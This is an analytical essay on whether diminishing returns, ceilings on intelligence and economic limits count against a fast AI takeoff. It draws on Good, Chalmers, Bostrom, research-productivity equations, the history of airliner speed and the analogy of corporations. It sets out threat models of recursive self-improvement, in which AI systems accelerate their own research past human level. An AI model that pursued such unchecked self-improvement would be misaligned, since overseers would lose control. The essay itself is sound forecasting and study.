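# Diminishing returns and complexity limits as objections to superintelligence

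## The objection and the claim it answers

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most accounts of how it might arise involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This process is called an intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating, and a fast takeoff if it takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months.

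Many critics doubt that progress could keep accelerating. They usually cite diminishing returns, in which each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. Airliners stopped getting faster, large companies have not grown without limit, and better computer chips have cost more and more to develop. The critics expect machine intelligence to follow the same pattern. Whether these precedents count against superintelligence depends on what an intelligence explosion would require.

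### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the claim its classic form in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (printed in a volume dated 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

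The argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on its maker, but not that the improvements would stay large. In an earlier sketch, published in the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) supposed that moving from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the expense many times over, but that a further small percentage increase in cost would then reach "the baby Newton and better". He took for granted that improvement would become much cheaper just as machines reached the human range.

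In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast the argument as an induction over a series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than its maker and so able to make a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. The induction depends on the premise that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker must therefore be able to make one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold until the machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10 per cent per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

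Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. Suppose a gain of 10 per cent allows a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most serious obstacle to do with intelligence itself, but still found the thesis plausible because small differences in human ability seem to make large differences in what people build. Chalmers gave the example of Alan Turing, whose design work led to the computer, when an average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one observation from the earliest days of computing cannot show that the proportion would hold over many generations.

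Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the premise in the form of a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

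According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached about human level, because the achievement would attract interest and investment. It would rise faster after a "crossover", the point where most of the effort comes from the system itself. He thought resistance would probably hold steady or fall, since a project could buy more hardware or let its system read what human civilisation has already written. He concluded that the rise to superintelligence would most likely take between minutes and years. In one of his worked models, which Thorstad summarises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

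The outcome depends heavily on resistance. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) worked through two cases in which effort is proportional to the system's own intelligence, plus a fixed contribution from outside researchers. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, it roughly cancels the growth in effort, and intelligence gains about the same amount each year. Benthall did not regard this as a decisive argument against an explosion. Resistance might well rise, because a system would make the easy discoveries first, but how steeply it rises is a factual question about research.

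### Three objections that critics often run together

Someone who predicts that AI will level off may mean that intelligence has a ceiling, that each gain requires more resources than the last, or that further gains will not be worth the resources. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

A ceiling is a level that a quantity cannot pass, however much input is added. Intelligence surely has some ceilings, and Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that may be at very different levels. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and still could not predict some chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Missing training data could limit a system in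 particular skills. Progress could also stall earlier because of limitations in the AI that started it.

The objection works only if at least one of these ceilings is low. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, reply similarly in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* they accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but deny that these will happen to fall close to the human range. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the existence of limits that AI must stop near human level. It leaves open how much room there is above that level, which may vary by kind of task.

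Other critics accept that higher levels of intelligence are attainable but argue that each step towards them takes more effort than the one before. On this view superintelligence is possible, and the dispute is about how long it would take. Economists track the effect through research productivity, which is the rate of progress in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously accept that research productivity tends to fall. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, lists diminishing returns first among the frictions that could prevent such an explosion. It cites computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where the same rate of progress has required substantially more labour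 over time. The other frictions it lists are limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time however able the researchers are.

Rising difficulty can impose a ceiling on progress. In Chalmers's series, where each gain is half the last, the total gain never passes 21 per cent, however many generations there are. Economists usually assume that research gets harder as some power of the level already reached, in which case progress slows but never stops. Ord points out that this result is a by-product of the formula, and that other formulas readily give a plateau.

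The remaining possibility is that better systems are feasible and affordable in principle, but nobody wants them enough to pay for them. Chalmers grouped this kind of disinclination with disasters and resource shortages, as things that keep people or machines from using a capacity they have. He also observed that most feedback loops in nature die down for lack of resources such as energy, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of better-than-human AI. If a technology stopped improving because its customers were satisfied, we learn little from it about how hard the next step would have been. Such a case is relevant to AI only if buyers would also lose interest in more capable AI.

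### Why diminishing returns do not settle the matter

In most fields, such as wing design, a successful piece of research does little to enlarge the workforce that produced it. If AI systems do AI research, though, better AI means more research effort, which may or may not keep up with the growing difficulty of further progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses one number to compare the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When that number is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. The number need not cross 1 at any particular level of AI capability.

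Economists have a standard research equation that allows for both effects. It descends from work by Charles Jones in 1995, and Ord gives it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each one's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers repeat one another's work or are hard to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a research staff of fixed size would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage falls as A rises.

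Technology has continued to advance despite a positive β because the number of researchers has grown. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, assuming that researchers never duplicate one another's work. Research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year over the same period. With those figures, the equation gives steady technological growth of roughly 1.4 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, the growth rate would fall towards zero.

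Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Let A stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work they get out of a unit of computing power. The size of the workforce is then computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = CA

Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant. Call it k, and the equation shrinks to:

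dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

When the growth exponent, p, equals 1, the technology improves by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. That percentage rises over time if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. Since p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, growth accelerates when the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

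Each doubling of efficiency, A, also doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. If no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), the time a doubling takes is the work it requires divided by the workforce, so each doubling takes 2^β/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes one year, the second takes 2^β/2 years.

| r | β | p | Cost of each doubling, relative to the one before | Successive doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
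|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, the workforce grows faster than the work required for each doubling, and the doublings shorten so quickly that even an unlimited number would take only about 3.4 years in total. At r = 1, the workforce and the work required grow at the same rate, so each doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.5, the work required quadruples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Because p is then zero, A grows linearly, the same result Benthall obtained by letting resistance rise with intelligence.

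Returns diminish at all three values, because each doubling takes more effort than the last, but progress slows only at r = 0.5. A critic who has shown that gains take increasing effort has shown that β is above zero. To show that progress will slow, the critic must also show that β is larger than λ. The difference is smaller when r is close to 1. A thousandfold gain takes about 6 years at r = 1.2 and about 25 at r = 0.8. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty.

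An older and more extreme calculation sets β to zero. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined that AI had taken over the work of doubling computing speed, so that each doubling also doubled the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. The sum is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that the work gets harder.

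### Limits of the equation

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Growth can follow one of these curves closely for a time, perhaps through many orders of magnitude, and then level off, much as populations do.

Ord's main correction concerns generation time, the time one pass through the self-improvement loop takes. In the equation, feedback is instantaneous, but real systems improve in steps. Better pretraining methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. If generation time has a minimum, only so many passes fit into a year, and A cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each step is. If each pass added a fixed percentage, growth would speed up while generation time was falling, settle into a fast exponential, and eventually flatten near some limit. A value of r above 1 therefore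 does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If every pass takes three months and doubles efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years.

The substitution L = CA also simplifies AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs. The equation includes only efficiency, so Ord describes the result as an explosion of efficiency or labour, and as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The substitution also biases the result upward, because it assumes that AI already does all the research. As long as some of the work still needs people, doubling A does not double the workforce.

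r can also change over time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for a period of self-amplification that ends because research has become harder, so a value above 1 today would not show how far the process could go.

### Four questions for each precedent

Aircraft, corporations, computer chips, chess engines, hard computational problems, forecasting and AI research have little in common as technologies, but the relevance of each to superintelligence depends on the same four questions.

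1. What are the input and the output? If one measure of a capability grows exponentially, the logarithm of that measure grows in a straight line, and both describe the same machine. Chalmers conceded that for almost any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between failures goes to infinity while its success rate merely reaches 100 per cent. "Diminishing returns" has no definite meaning until the critic has named the input, the output and the scale.

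2. Does the output help to produce more of itself? Most useful technologies do this a little. *Superintelligence 6* offers a rough calculation for Google: if its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Better chips likewise power better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues note. What they think may set AI apart is the share of the work involved. With research fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years, an expansion that took the population of US researchers seven decades. A precedent with weak feedback can inform an estimate of β, but it cannot show what happens when the workforce grows along with the technology.

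3. Did physics, cost or a lack of demand cause the slowdown? A physical barrier is evidence of a ceiling on the quantity it governs, and other quantities may have no such barrier. Rising cost is evidence about β. Weak demand is evidence about customers. The causes can also combine, as when a physical effect makes the next step so expensive that customers decline to pay for it.

4. How far above the natural or human level did the slowdown come? A ceiling at a thousand times human ability would prove the critics right about limits and still leave room for superintelligence. The starting point matters as well. Even at r = 0.5, in the worked example, the first two doublings take only three years, so a process that is already fading can pass the human level if it begins close enough to it.

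## Aircraft speed: why airliners stopped getting faster

Aircraft are a favourite example of a technology that improved quickly for decades and then stopped. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski traced this history in *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers published on his site, Idle Words. In the 1920s an airliner such as the Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s flew at 333 km/h, Boeing's Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 km/h and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000 km/h. Cegłowski suggested that an engineer who had watched this progress would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014. The most advanced airliner that year, the Boeing 787, flew at about 900 km/h.

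Boeing's historical catalogue, which also covers the Douglas aircraft the company inherited, mostly supports what he says. The last column gives the catalogue's speeds, converted from miles per hour.

| Airliner | First flight | Cegłowski's figure (km/h) | Boeing's figure (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 | 1924 | 170 | – |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1935 | 333 | 309 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1947 | 480 | 483 |
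| Boeing 707 | 1957 | nearly 1,000 | 966 |
| Boeing 787 | 2009 | about 900 | about 900 (Mach 0.85) |

Cegłowski's figure for the DC-3 is a little high, and the apparent fall in speed since the 707 depends on which of the 707's speeds one uses. GCC Ports' *Aircraft Technical Data* lists a maximum cruising speed of 1,000 km/h for one early version but an economical cruising speed of 897 km/h, which is close to the speed of today's airliners. "Plateau" is therefore a safer description than "decline". The earlier rise was also uneven. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707*, the change from propellers to jets raised airliner speeds from about 560 to 950 km/h, the largest single gain in the history of commercial flight.

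Even so, airliner speed rose nearly sixfold between the mid-1920s and the 707's first passenger services in 1958. That is about 5 per cent a year, or a doubling every 13 years. If that rate had continued, airliners would have reached the speed of an orbiting spacecraft, about 28,000 km/h, in the early 2020s.

### Drag, heat and fuel

Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10 per cent faster means about 21 per cent more drag, as Slate explained in 2011. Drag rises even faster near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h in the cold air at cruising height. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so parts of the flow go supersonic before the aircraft does, creating shock waves that add a great deal of drag. Sweeping the wings back delays this effect but makes the aircraft larger and heavier. At Mach 0.85, or 85 per cent of the speed of sound, an airliner flies just below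 the speeds at which drag rises most steeply.

An aircraft that pushes through the sound barrier next has to cope with heat. Air that comes to rest against the nose warms up, and a standard formula gives its temperature:

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number. At a typical high-altitude temperature of 217 K (−56 °C), the air at the nose of a 787 is at about −25 °C. At Mach 2 it is at about 117 °C, near the limit of what ordinary aircraft aluminium can withstand over a long service life. At Mach 3.2 it is close to 390 °C, and designers have to use titanium or a similar material. Faster aircraft therefore cost more to build as well as to fly.

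These effects matter to airlines mainly because they raise fuel costs. In *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, posted by the MIT School of Engineering in 2009, aeronautics professor Mark Drela called fuel economy the main issue. He pointed to the high-bypass engine, which has a very wide front fan and sends up to 93 per cent of the air around the turbine instead of through it. An engine uses less fuel for the same thrust when it moves more air more slowly. High-bypass engines work best at somewhat lower speeds, and a slower aircraft can also have less wing sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper.

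Manufacturers kept improving aircraft in ways other than speed. Boeing says the 787 uses 20 per cent less fuel than similarly sized aircraft. A DC-3 could fly about 2,400 km without refuelling, and the 787-9 can fly more than 14,800. A critic who measured progress by range instead of speed would have found a sixfold improvement, and might not have chosen aircraft as an example of diminishing returns.

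### Booms, bans and the value of an hour

A supersonic aircraft produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. Cegłowski recounts that the US Air Force flew supersonic over Oklahoma City for six months and found that the noise bothered people. Drela described the boom as "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners. People also worried that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, banned civil supersonic flight over land, and many other countries passed similar bans.

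Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the American supersonic project failed two years before the ban. Boeing won a government contract at the end of 1966 to build a prototype airliner that would cruise at Mach 2.7, and 26 airlines ordered 122 of the planes. The government withdrew its funding in 1971, before the prototype was finished. Boom Supersonic argues in *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* that manufacturers built large supersonic airliners before they had the technology to make them efficient, and that the ban then destroyed the business case for better ones. Boom hopes to sell supersonic airliners, so it has an interest in describing the obstacles as temporary, but its account fits the order of events.

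Cegłowski put more weight on demand. He said very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Arithmetic supports him. Journey time is distance divided by speed, so each doubling of speed saves half as many hours as the last. On a trip of 5,600 km, roughly New York to London, going from 170 to 340 km/h saves about 16 hours. The next three doublings save about eight, four and two hours. Faster aircraft don't shorten the time spent getting to and through the airport. Even if speed had kept doubling every 13 years, each doubling would have saved passengers less time and required more fuel.

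No single cause was enough to stop airliners from getting faster. Drag made supersonic flight expensive but not impossible, and passengers would not pay that much for the hours they saved. The sonic boom ruled out overland routes, which might have spread the cost over more flights.

### Aircraft that did go faster

Airliner speeds levelled off far below what engineers could achieve. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003. North American Aviation's Valkyrie, a bomber that made test flights in the mid-1960s, could cruise at three times the speed of sound. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, flew at such speeds for decades. In July 1976 Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set the world speed record in one, at 2,193.64 mph (3,530 km/h), and the record still stood forty years later (General Aviation News,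 2016). Joersz recalled in Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* that the SR-71 normally flew at Mach 3.2, so the record flight did not strain the aircraft. Rockets have carried people at orbital speed, about 30 times the speed of an airliner, since 1961.

The speed record itself did stop rising, though, soon after its fastest growth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* looked at official records from 1903 to 1976 for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. Until 1956 the record grew by an average of 16 mph a year. That year a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record in one flight by as much as 19 years of growth at the earlier rate. From then until 1965 the record grew by an average of 129 mph a year, eight times the earlier rate. It last rose in 1976. An observer in 1965 who expected the acceleration to continue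 would have been badly wrong.

Unlike the airlines, the US Air Force had military reasons to want speed, and it paid for aircraft nearly four times as fast as an airliner. But its interest did not last either, and nobody paid for a successor that would have broken the SR-71's speed record.

### Civil supersonic flight in 2026

In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the overland ban by 3 December of that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that date, but on 2 July 2026 it proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. Operators could fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States if they showed that the boom's pressure at ground level would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. The limit would also cover secondary booms, which Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight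 Over Land* (2026) describes as bouncing or bending through the atmosphere before reaching the ground.

The proposal relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, and the difference bends the shock wave upwards. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, the boom never reaches the ground. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that Boom Supersonic flew its XB-1 demonstrator this way in February 2025. The gain in speed is modest, because in still air the technique works only while the aircraft is slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 1,225 km/h. That is around a third faster than a 787 and much slower than Concorde.

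Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August. *National Law Review's FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights (2026)* quotes the FAA describing the standard as the first of several steps. Manufacturers still need noise rules for take-off and landing before they can certify a supersonic airliner, and the government aims to finish those by mid-2027. A bill to the same effect passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 and was waiting in the Senate that summer. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) mentions the prospect of three-hour flights from New York to London. Concorde could do that under the old rules, since the route is nearly all ocean, and it still served only a small, wealthy market. The new rules will test how much of the plateau was due to regulation. Cheap supersonic travel would support Boom's explanation, but if airlines still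 do not buy the aircraft, fuel costs and the small value of the hours saved would be the better explanation.

### What the precedent can support

A critic of superintelligence can argue from this history that working prototypes of more capable AI would not guarantee that anyone keeps paying for the next step. When airliner speed levelled off, prototypes of the next generation were already flying. Airlines had placed orders, and Boeing had put its best engineers on the supersonic project. According to Cegłowski, Boeing gave the 747 to its "B team" as a stopgap that would carry freight once the faster aircraft arrived. The people who knew the most and had the most money at stake expected the trend to continue, but it ended for economic reasons they had failed to weigh properly.

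The AI researcher Colin Raffel applied this argument to language models in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), suggesting that at some point further improvement may no longer justify the cost. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold each year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. Much smaller models already do many jobs well, and Raffel doubts that someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He also describes what happened when the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, a leading model, to fix a small fault in a user interface. It built an elaborate system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines.

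In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks people could have foreseen what happened to aircraft speed. He describes the speed record as a succession of three or four technologies, each of which improved until it neared its limit and gave way to the next. He says a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last one, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a replacement. He names nobody who did so at the time, and the 122 orders suggest it was harder than it looks in hindsight. His main point is that the burden of proof falls on someone who expects AI to level off before some particular point, who should either offer a model of why or accept a default forecast. Every exponential trend ends eventually, but that fact alone doesn't show when.

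Alexander assumes by default that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version of this rule, a trend that is t years old has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent. In 1965, when aircraft speed records had been rising for 62 years, the same rule would have given an 11/73, or 15 per cent, chance that the rise would end by 1976, as it did. The rule would have misled a forecaster in 1965, but not badly, and someone who had studied the costs of supersonic flight could have done better.

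Cegłowski's own forecast illustrates the opposite mistake, because demand that looks satisfied can revive when people find a new use for the product. He used aircraft to argue that computing was levelling off too, partly because chip clock speeds had stopped rising around 2005. He said the industry was turning away from very high performance "because most people don't need it". That may have been true of the computers people used in 2014. Twelve years later, Raffel, who likes the aircraft parable, concedes that the talk has not entirely aged well, and his figures for training costs show how much computing power one new use can absorb.

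### Faster than any bird

Aircraft also became much faster than any bird before their speeds levelled off. A peregrine falcon, the fastest bird, exceeds 300 km/h only in a dive. An airliner cruises at about three times that speed, and the SR-71 flew at more than ten times it. Machine intelligence that levelled off comparably far above human intelligence would still be superintelligence.

The reply works because airliners were limited by shock waves, fuel prices and noise complaints, which have nothing to do with birds. It would have been a coincidence if those limits had taken effect at the speed of a falcon. But this does not show that machines would surpass human intelligence by a similar margin. Speed has a natural zero and a natural unit, so "three times as fast" has a clear meaning, but there is no agreed scale on which a mind could be three times as intelligent as a person.

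Cegłowski made a related point in a second talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), although the talk argued against worrying about superintelligence. Before attacking Nick Bostrom's case, he set out its premises, including that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He said that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could not produce motorcycles directly and had to produce people first. Similarly, there may be minds far more intelligent than ours that evolution could never have reached. The limit might be two or sixty thousand times human intelligence, and Cegłowski called this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

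The cheetah argument shows that the best natural example is not evidence of an upper limit. It doesn't show how hard it is to surpass that example, which in the case of land speed had to wait for engines, fuel and roads. Later in the talk, Cegłowski also questioned whether intelligence can be maximised at all. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much cleverer being might be crippled by existential despair. He offered no evidence for this and seems to have been half joking. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued more seriously that intelligence has an optimum, a claim that belongs with the limits of forecasting.

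### Feedback and demand

Faster aircraft do not design faster aircraft, so aviation lacked the feedback that AI research could have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) gives an example. If an AI system discovered a faster way to do the arithmetic in a neural network, it could install the change, restart, and then work better on the next problem. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons could not upgrade their own brain like this.

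Cegłowski doubted that AI would be so easy to modify. He argued that a surgeon cannot find the part of the brain that is good at surgery and improve it over and over, and that trained neural networks may be just as tangled. He thought the only practical way to improve one was to retrain it on more data. Retraining is slow, so this would lengthen each round of improvement. The feedback would remain, though, because AI systems can also improve the methods and code used in retraining.

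Feedback is a good answer to the claim that research keeps getting harder, but a weaker answer to the problem of running costs, which stopped airliners from getting faster. However little a supersonic airliner had cost Boeing to design, every flight would still have burned more fuel than a subsonic one. AI can avoid this problem if research lowers the cost of training and running the systems, and so far it has. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to one sixty-fourth after four years. Supersonic flight had no comparable savings. Raffel takes the figure as a reason to shrink existing models instead of building bigger ones, but the same savings would make bigger ones cheaper too.

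Demand for faster aircraft is limited because they can save a passenger at most the length of the journey. Better reasoning has many uses, and some, such as finding a drug or a cheaper material, are worth more the harder they are. MIRI observed that there are obvious profits in systems that solve a wider variety of practical problems more quickly. Raffel is probably right that most everyday requests do not need a stronger model, but that matters less if a few buyers with hard problems will cover the cost. Concorde's few wealthy passengers could not fund a successor because each aircraft carried only a limited number of them, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training a model over any number of customers.

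Those buyers may be too few, or they may stop paying. Governments paid for speed during the Cold War and for six Moon landings, then lost interest in going further. Public objections could also hold back AI, as objections to sonic booms held back supersonic flight, and Raffel mentions energy use as one possible objection. The replies therefore do not refute the economic version of the plateau argument, but that argument needs evidence about the market for AI, which the history of airliners cannot provide.

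### Are human brains close to a limit?

The comparison with birds assumes that evolution left human intelligence far below what is possible, as it did with the speed of a falcon. There are biological reasons to think this assumption is correct.

Energy is one constraint on the human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, around a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and for most of human history that energy had to come from scarce food. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts has a million times as much power. Childbirth is another constraint, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Some anthropologists think that the mother's energy supply, not her pelvis, determines when a baby must be born, but neither limit applies to a machine.

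Nerves are also slow. The fastest fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres per second, while light in an optical cable travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Cegłowski, summarising the case for superintelligence, said that computers can work tens of thousands of times faster than people. He later objected that a young AI would still have to learn from the world and from people, at the pace of real events. MIRI answered that a machine can learn from many places at once. By its estimate, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years sees about 100,000 in all, and Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. Medical records leave out much of what a doctor notices in the room, so this figure is too high, but the advantage would be large even if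 the true figure were much lower.

The timing of human evolution also suggests that we are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that people today have much the same mental abilities as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago. On an evolutionary timescale, our species built civilisation almost as soon as any of its members could. The commenter compared us with the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach with primitive lungs. Later animals were much better at living on land.

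The commenter was answering DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who granted that humans may be the least intelligent "universal learners" but thought the crucial step was becoming one at all. On this view, a person with enough time, and paper or a computer to extend their memory, can grasp anything a more intelligent mind can. A machine might think faster and hold more in mind, but there would be no second leap like the one from chimpanzees to people. Other participants asked where the line falls, given that plenty of humans could not master quantum physics in any amount of time. Even if DragonGod is right, it may make little practical difference, since DragonGod accepted that such a machine might finish in a reasonable time work that would take human scientists centuries.

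A stronger objection is that if more intelligence gave humans such large advantages, natural selection should have kept increasing it until the drawbacks of a further increase outweighed the benefits. Our brains would then mark the point where returns had already fallen steeply. But the drawbacks for humans were greater food needs, dangerous births and long childhoods, while machines face different constraints on computing power. Evolution may also have stopped early for reasons unrelated to the returns. A clever individual bears all the drawbacks of a larger brain while the rest of the group shares in its discoveries, and a few hundred thousand years is a short time for redesigning an organ.

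One form of the objection does carry over to machines, which is that each improvement in thinking may take a multiple of the computation needed for the last, whether neurons or chips do the work. Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, explained in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) why differences between people are poor evidence on this, even though human brains are all much alike and some people achieve far more than others. Chalmers relied on such differences when he used Turing to support the proportionality thesis. In a yard full of rocket cars, some might barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. You might fix one in an afternoon, but you couldn't infer from that how long it took to design a rocket car. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, the ablest people are less damaged copies of a shared design, and the gap between them and everyone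 else does not measure the difficulty of producing a better design.

The biological evidence therefore makes a ceiling at the human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how much ability a machine would gain from more computing power. A millionfold advantage in computing power is only about 20 doublings. That would be ample for superintelligence if each doubling added a great deal to a machine's ability, but it might not be enough if each added very little.

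## Corporations: groups that outperform individuals but have not exploded

Human brains have changed little since prehistory, but people can do much more by working together. A large company can design a microprocessor or an airliner, which no individual could do, and it can spend its profits on getting better at such work. Some critics of fast takeoff regard companies as superhuman intelligences that already improve themselves, and ask why none has undergone an intelligence explosion.

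### Naam and Benthall on companies

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made this argument in 2014 in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. It has three premises:

1. A large company is already more intelligent than any individual human.
2. Some companies use their own products to make better ones. Intel, for example, designs its chips on computers that run on Intel chips.
3. No company's intelligence has run away.

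Naam concluded that superhuman intelligence and self-improvement are not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects AI to cause one therefore has to identify something that AI will have and Intel lacks.

He also objected to comparing an AI with one person. Thousands of people contribute to a leading AI system, so a machine as able as one engineer would add very little to the effort that produced it. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him comparing an AI with "the entire team that built it (not just a single human)". Naam combined this objection with the claim that designing better minds gets steeply harder, which is a question about computational complexity.

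Sebastian Benthall, whose model of rising resistance is described above, had earlier compared organisations with AI on the forum LessWrong, in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He counted an organisation's computers and software as part of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told him that organisations were poor candidates for superintelligence because they are not better than people at everything, and because their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that an oil company doesn't need to compose music to achieve its goals, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers. He added that organisations with enough money can buy more computing power and pay for AI research.

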